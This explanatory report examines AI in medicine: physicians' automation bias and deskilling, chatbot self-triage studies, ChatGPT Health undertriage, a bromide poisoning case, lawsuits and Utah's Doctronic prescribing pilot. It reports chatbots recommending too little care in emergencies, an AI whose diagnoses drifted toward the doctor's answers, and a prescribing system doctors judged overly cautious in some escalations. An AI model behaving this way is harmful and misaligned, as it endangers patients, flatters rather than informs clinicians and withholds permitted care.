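The gain is zero when *R* is about 1.8 times *W* (0.643 ÷ 0.354). In a clinic with 300 such disagreements a year, doctors would gain about 129 right answers and lose 35 if the assistant were right in 200 of them. If it were right in only 100, they would gain 64 and lose 71. Doctors would lose more right answers than they gained once they were initially right in about 194 of the 300.

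In Chanda's experiment, *R* was 48 and *W* was 171, a ratio of 0.28. The ratio would have to be more than six times as high for the assistant to do net harm. The threshold is above 1 because the physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. If they had followed both equally often, the assistant would have done net harm if it was wrong in more than half of the disagreements.

This also means that an assistant can be less accurate than the doctor and still help. If their mistakes were independent, doctors who are right 71% of the time on their own would become more accurate with an assistant that was right more than about 57% of the time.

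But the threshold was only about 1.2 to 1 when a citation seemed supportive, compared with 4.25 to 1 when none did, so an assistant that attached persuasive sources to its mistakes would become harmful much sooner. The overall figure is also imprecise. Calculating it from the ends of the two confidence intervals gives anything from about 1.2 to 1 up to 3.3 to 1.

The calculation assumes that reliance stays constant, but it probably would not. Doctors who noticed frequent mistakes would grow more sceptical, and those who had used a good assistant for a year might stop checking it. The calculation also treats all answers as equally important. If losing a right answer did twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one did good, the threshold would fall to about 0.9 to 1.

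### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which the researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice, whereas the physicians in Chanda's study saw mistakes that CORA had made itself. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. One group got the recommendations unchanged, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

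About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Assessors who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the gap on those cases would be about 28 points if the groups did equally well on the rest.

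Wrong advice probably misled some doctors in the flawed-advice group, but the whole group also missed the help that correct advice gave the others, so this gap does not measure the harm from wrong advice alone. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Its error rate was also artificially high, with errors in half of the cases compared with one in eight for CORA.

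Doctors also defer to AI that reads images. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate beside each image. Each time, they assessed half the images under time pressure.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but about 7% of the time it led them to replace a correct assessment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The experiment covered only one online task. Because the experts made their two estimates two weeks apart, some of the reversals may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

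A percentage like this depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how easily doctors give in. Chanda's physicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice in only 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but in 35% of the cases where that could happen. In a trial of an AI system for lung pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were misled by a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so they had few chances to be misled. A hospital whose assistant had begun to fail more often could not rely on such a low figure.

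### Loss of skill

All these experiments test doctors while they are using the AI. Regular use might also make doctors worse at working without it, and so less able to notice when it fails. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems for this task mark suspicious spots on the video screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at these centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. They excluded the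 first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

The share of unassisted examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. A loss of attention is a more natural explanation than a loss of skill. Scientific American reports that the researchers suggest continuous exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused".

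The study cannot establish that the AI caused the fall. It had no comparison centre without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Patients in the later period were younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was greater at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Good doctors may have had more skill to lose, but the same pattern would appear if those centres' autumn rates had been high by chance.

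The consequences for patients are also unclear. Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer, and the average number found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But these growths are rare, and 1,443 examinations were too few to rule out a modest decline.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised doctors' detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A centre that always used the system might still benefit overall, and would suffer mainly when the system was unavailable or wrong. But if using AI makes doctors less attentive without it, a trial in which the same doctors alternate between working with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit, because their unassisted work will be worse than it was before they used AI.

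### Which remedies work

Developers often try to prevent over-reliance by showing the reasons for an answer, but the evidence that this works is poor. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Chanda's results fit this pattern. Explanations and citations give a doctor something to check, but they also make the answer more persuasive, so a busy doctor may accept it without checking.

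Training is not enough either. The doctors in Pakistan had completed their 20-hour course, and many still followed planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. But it is hard to teach people to notice an influence they cannot distinguish from good advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students' sense of being influenced did not show whether the AI had helped them.

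Another proposal is for doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which should at least prevent the AI from setting their starting point. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study of endocrinology cases, gives this some support. Physicians in the study rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but they were more susceptible when the AI's output came early and with little to help them interpret it. However, all of Chanda's physicians answered first, and they still gave up 35% of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

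*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared showing clinicians an AI's analysis before they answered with showing it afterward. Seventy US clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it. With conventional resources alone, clinicians scored 75%. The difference between the 85% and 82% scores could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

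This does not refute the case for answering first. The AI alone scored about as well as the assisted clinicians or better, so anything that drew them towards its answers tended to raise their scores. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so they did not measure how well either order protects against them. After consulting the AI, clinicians who had answered first scored higher on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

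Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's diagnoses shifted towards the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first and 3% of the time when the AI did. An AI that has already read the doctor's answer may therefore agree with it instead of giving a second opinion. For doctors to benefit from answering first, a hospital would probably have to hide their answers from the AI until it had given its own.

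Warning doctors about particular answers has produced the most promising result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, the average rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation, shown with a green, amber or red light. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

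Unlike general training, the light showed physicians which answers needed a closer look, so they could become more sceptical of bad advice without rejecting good advice. The trial tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to catch because a person had inserted them. On a hard case, several models may make the same mistake, which would turn the light green.

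In Wu and colleagues' tests, review by a different model improved plans by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than a model's review of its own work. But adding a reviewer did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model making the final check.

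## Patients who ask chatbots whether they need care

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A nurse usually does it when somebody arrives at an emergency department, but people also do it for themselves when they decide whether to wait, book an appointment or call an ambulance. Undertriage means choosing a level of care that is too low, which can be fatal. Overtriage means choosing one that is too high, which wastes a visit and makes other patients wait longer.

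A nurse knows which questions to ask and can see that a patient is short of breath. A chatbot usually has only what the patient types, and the patient may not know which symptom matters. The patient then has to judge the answer alone. Even the physicians in Chanda's study abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the assistant contradicted them. A patient has far less knowledge with which to check the advice, and is even less likely to notice what it omits.

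### An experiment with the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. The options were self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

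Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

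The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, and a little under half of its members named one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, which was about 43% of the time overall. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The chatbots did not measurably help people decide where to go, and they left people with a poorer idea of what might be wrong than an ordinary search did. The comparison was demanding because the NHS website is free and written for the public. In a country without such a site, a chatbot might help more than a search. The participants were also paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms. Someone in real pain could answer questions that the scenario did not cover and would have more reason to try, though fear might make them worse at it.

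### Where the conversations failed

The chatbots missed some relevant conditions because of what people told them, and people left out more when they wrote down their answers.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
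| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Bean's team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two others were given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is the classic sign of such a bleed, so the missing detail may explain the different advice. But the remaining symptoms could also indicate meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache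 began.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's list. Copying the whole list would have roughly doubled their score, because the scoring did not penalise wrong answers. A real patient would gain less from the whole list, because if it included both a tension headache and a brain haemorrhage, they would still not know whether to go to hospital.

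More of the errors about the level of care came from the models themselves. They were wrong in 44% of cases even when given the full scenario, so a perfect conversation would still often have led to bad advice.

Standard tests did not predict any of this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while people using them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients, played by a language model, chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, but how well they did on each scenario was only weakly related to how well people did.

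*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association, which should stop it from skipping important questions. It followed them correctly 99.1% of the time in tests with simulated users, but its accuracy may be lower with real patients, since a frightened person may answer less clearly.

### Tests of newer models

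Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models were old by the time the study appeared. Newer models still recommend too little care in some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%).

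*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses in which a chatbot rated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent than it was. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23. A user could learn little from these ratings, because the chatbots reported high confidence in about 96% of their answers.

By design, each message in the psychiatric study contained every fact needed for the right answer, but Bean's participants often left some out. Current models would almost certainly do better than GPT-4o on Bean's scenarios if they received the full text. Whether they would help people more depends on how well the models ask questions and how clearly they state the answer, and neither of these tests measures that.

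### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York were testing it within days. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies.

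The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. Three physicians set the correct answer on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

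Only four of the 60 cases were unambiguous emergencies, and they covered two conditions: severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In 33 of the 64 responses to these cases, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma cases. In one response, it noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, then played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

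The team later tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the rate of undertriage from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither estimates how many real emergencies the product misses. It is more informative that ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies that look dramatic from the start and did worse on those that develop gradually. It also overtriaged 65% of the cases that needed only care at home, mostly by recommending a routine appointment.

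The test also covered the banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results but in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the danger. It appeared in only four of 14 suicide-related cases. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Medical Economics that the banner appeared more reliably for lower-risk cases than for people who described how they would hurt themselves.

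OpenAI disputed the study's method, according to Medical Economics. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Yet OpenAI also advertised that the product could recommend how urgently to see a clinician, which is triage.

The journal's reviewers had also criticised the method. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer doubted that patients would write such orderly messages, and another doubted that people in a true emergency would consult a chatbot at all. Ramaswamy's team answered that some would, because the product is free, available at all hours and open to urgent questions.

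In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the 60 cases on six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work. With the original prompt, which requires a one-letter answer from four options and does not allow clarifying questions, the models undertriaged the four emergency cases 17% of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient-style wording but required a one-letter answer, the rate was 21%.

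The prose answers counted as misses all advised seeing a doctor the same day. Many added conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a test showed high levels of ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis. The scale has no level for such advice, so the graders recorded it as care within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro's team points out that a real patient could reply with the test result and get firmer advice, whereas the experiment stopped after one message. A physician on the team also disputed that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. An earlier version of the paper argued that models perform better in ordinary conversation, but the researchers dropped this as a general claim after the second experiment.

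Their results are a good reason not to apply the 52% figure to chatbots in general, but they are less reassuring about how patients would fare. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is sensible advice for somebody who owns a ketone test, uses it correctly and reads to the end of the answer. Many of Bean's participants failed at the simpler task of reporting all their symptoms, so we cannot assume that a second exchange with the chatbot would correct the first.

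### What people would do without a chatbot

Nadkarni told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited, and the polls on waiting times and cost support this. People in Bean's control group, who had a search engine and the NHS website instead of a chatbot, chose the wrong level of care more than half the time. A chatbot that recognises a stroke could save the life of someone who would otherwise have gone to bed without seeking help.

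Chatbots can also help patients in ways that have little to do with triage. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary for family doctors, lists summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment among the useful tasks. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a chatbot can explain a diagnosis in plain language as often as the patient wants, without hurry or embarrassment. It also cites a study in which exercises supported by a language model helped 67% of participants with negative thinking, and evidence that chatbots can relieve depression and anxiety, though nobody has yet shown that the effect lasts.

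The people with the poorest access to care may receive the worst answers. DeVerna and colleagues cite tests in which chatbots' health answers were substantially less accurate and less consistent in other languages than in English. Overtriage can also worsen access. If a chatbot sends two in three people with a minor complaint to a doctor, it adds to the waiting times that led them to use a chatbot.

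### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-documented case of harm began with a question to a chatbot about diet. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

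A blood test appeared to show far too much chloride, but some laboratory machines mistake bromide for chloride. After consulting poison specialists, the doctors suspected bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter sedatives contained bromide. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

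Once he had improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had used sodium bromide that he bought online after consulting ChatGPT.

The doctors could establish the poison, its level in his blood and his own account of how he came to take it, but they could not see his conversation with ChatGPT. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to uses such as cleaning. Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT told him to swap table salt for sodium bromide, but the case report does not establish this.

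When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show whether he mentioned food or ignored a warning. When the case first appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Live Science that the company was working to reduce such risks and training its products to encourage users to seek professional advice.

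### The Florida lawsuit

On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and that he nearly died as a result. He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of putting user engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

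These are allegations, and the court would have to decide what ChatGPT advised and whether Winters would have gone to a doctor sooner without it. The second question is hard to answer because Bean's participants underestimated urgency with or without a chatbot. The State of Florida had filed a separate suit on 1 June. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice, among other harms.

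### Harm that leaves no record

Kaicheng Yang and colleagues argue in the journal *Nature Health* that cases like the bromide poisoning are hard to find because they leave no trace outside the chatbot company. According to Digital Trends' summary of the paper, a doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart and harmful drug effects can enter reporting systems, but a chatbot conversation may be visible only to the user and the company, so neither doctors nor regulators can spot a pattern.

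In the bromide case, the doctors learned about ChatGPT only because the patient recovered enough to tell them. Undertriage is even harder to detect. If somebody follows advice to wait and dies at home, the death certificate will record a blood clot or a heart attack, and nobody may think to check the phone for a chatbot conversation. For the same reason, a hospital can't tell how many of its patients came in time because a chatbot sent them. The few published cases show that harm can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

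According to Digital Trends, Yang's team wants companies to let people retrieve their past conversations and to set up ways of detecting dangerous answers. The researchers also ask lawmakers to consider making companies whose chatbots give medical guidance liable for malpractice, as doctors are. The conversations would help a doctor only if the patient was able and willing to share them. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent errors, but an injured user would still need access to the conversation as evidence. But a company liable for every missed emergency might make its chatbot send nearly everyone to hospital.

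The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues in *AI in Healthcare* (2026) that governments should require companies to report safety problems with chatbots and make it easy for users to report them, perhaps by adapting existing product safety rules. He writes that companies currently treat such data as commercially sensitive. He thinks health chatbots are usually safe but harm a few people, especially those with mental health problems.

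Company reports alone would miss many cases, because companies seldom learn what happened to the patients their chatbots advised. Hospitals treat the patients but don't see the advice, so estimating a rate of harm would require somebody to link the advice to the outcomes. Hospitals could start without a new law by asking patients on admission whether they had consulted a chatbot, as they already ask about medicines and supplements.

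## AI prescribing in Utah

The chatbots that Bean and Ramaswamy tested could only give advice, so users still needed a doctor for any prescription. In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic decides whether to recommend renewing a patient's prescription. Under the company's agreement with the state, the system may eventually send renewals to pharmacies without a doctor's prior approval. As of October 2026, doctors still had to approve every renewal, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Origo. The doctors have mostly agreed with the system, but the planned tests are too small to show that it would be safe without them.

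### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes a safety plan that sets out what happens when a patient runs out of a drug such as lisinopril, which is commonly used for high blood pressure. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

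1. The patient opens a free account. Doctronic must disclose that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. An outside service then verifies their identity.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If the dose has changed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
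4. The system asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it escalates the case to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and may refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Each renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore.

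The system gets most of its information about a patient's current health from the patient. Surescripts shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled, but it does not reliably show the latest blood tests or a specialist's reason for stopping a drug. A commentator quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of somebody renewing lisinopril, but the system cannot. It has to detect low blood pressure by asking about symptoms such as dizziness, and many of Bean's participants left out symptoms that mattered.

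### The regulatory sandbox and the drug list

In 2024, Utah created a regulatory sandbox for AI, an arrangement in which a company can test a product under supervision while the regulator suspends particular rules. Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2024) allows the state to sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which permits a company to use AI despite a law or rule that might prevent it. The state's AI policy office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry to grant one, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page.

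For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which promised not to treat the system's renewals as unlicensed practice. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once by up to a year. Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

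The original list had 192 drugs, ranging from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the memorandum proposes requiring laboratory results for patients who renew any of the three.

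### How doctors' review is phased out

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

These are the figures in the signed agreement, but other accounts differ. Dinsmore describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a much stricter test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in stage two. The state can amend the plan in writing, so these accounts may reflect later changes or be wrong.

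The pilot was in stage one after about three months, according to the status report on the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, and Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still there after seven. The state says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the pilot can move to the next stage. The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no required results, so the decision is largely up to the state.

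In stage one, a doctor who spots a mistake can stop the prescription. In stage two, the patient may have been taking the drug for days before a doctor spots the mistake. In stage three, no doctor will look at most renewals. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and one was dangerous, a 10% sample would include a dangerous renewal about once every ten months, and a 5% sample about once every 20. Pharmacists, patients or the automated monitor that Doctronic runs on every conversation might detect the problem sooner. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

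### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

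The table converts the percentages to counts per 1,000 requests. It assumes that a doctor who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the prescription.

| Per 1,000 requests | Doctor would renew | Doctor wanted more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Doctors and the system agreed on about 85% of requests. Doctors wanted more information in 258 cases, and the system escalated 193 of them, or 75%. If the doctors were right, the system would have renewed a quarter of the prescriptions that needed a closer look.

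Some of the doctors may have been too cautious. When the first doctor wanted more information before a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually agreed with the system. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the renewals the system recommended, a result that *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls "very reasonable". If one doctor's approval is enough to count a renewal as correct, the system would have missed about 10% of the cases that needed more information.

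But the second review apparently covered only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655 that the first approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good result for the system, but it also means one doctor's approval is an imperfect test of whether a renewal was right.

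Doctronic told the state that the disagreements in its early reports carried no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state.

### What agreement measures

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the system did not ask about it, the system and the doctor could both wrongly approve the renewal. The agreement rate measures how often the system and a doctor reach the same conclusion from the same information, but not whether that information is complete.

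The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they assessed recommendations the system had already made. Skitka's students and Chanda's physicians often followed wrong advice in that position. The state has since started an independent review. But even an independent doctor could only judge whether a renewal looked right, and finding out whether patients were harmed would require following up with them. An agreement rate also gives a mistake about vitamin E the same weight as one about a blood thinner.

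The American College of Physicians has urged Utah's medical board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. It also wants doctors to keep overseeing the system, and patient harm to be reported as part of the pilot.

### What 250 clean cases would show

Suppose doctors review all 250 patients in stage one and find no dangerous renewals. The rule applied to Penda's trial, three divided by the number of patients, then gives the highest plausible failure rate, *p*. It comes from setting the chance that *n* independent cases all go well, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, at 5%:

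*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

If a review of 250 cases finds no dangerous renewals, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 1.2%, or 120 dangerous renewals in every 10,000. The true rate could be far lower. With the same clean record, the limit is about 3% for 100 cases and about 0.24% for all 1,250 patients in the first two stages.

The calculation rests on three generous assumptions. The first is that reviewers notice every failure. If they noticed only half, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.4% even if they reported no failures in 250 cases.

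It also depends on the test cases resembling later ones. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients is an average of 1.3 per drug. Doctors would probably see dozens of renewals for common blood pressure drugs and none for many others, so good results would be little evidence about the rarer drugs. It therefore matters whether the 250 applies to the whole pilot or to each drug class.

The third assumption is that the system stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overly cautious. The company also hopes to add more drugs. Fewer needless escalations would help patients, but a system that approves more readily could also make more dangerous mistakes, which its earlier record would not rule out. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, calls the risk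 of changes without fresh scrutiny "scope creep", according to TechTarget. A clean sample would be even weaker evidence against a hidden fault that appeared only in rare circumstances.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without such checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

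The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

The reply is convincing about stage one, because suspending the pilot in April would have removed little risk and stopped the collection of data. The reply is much less convincing about the later stages, because most of the protection it relies on will be gone by then.

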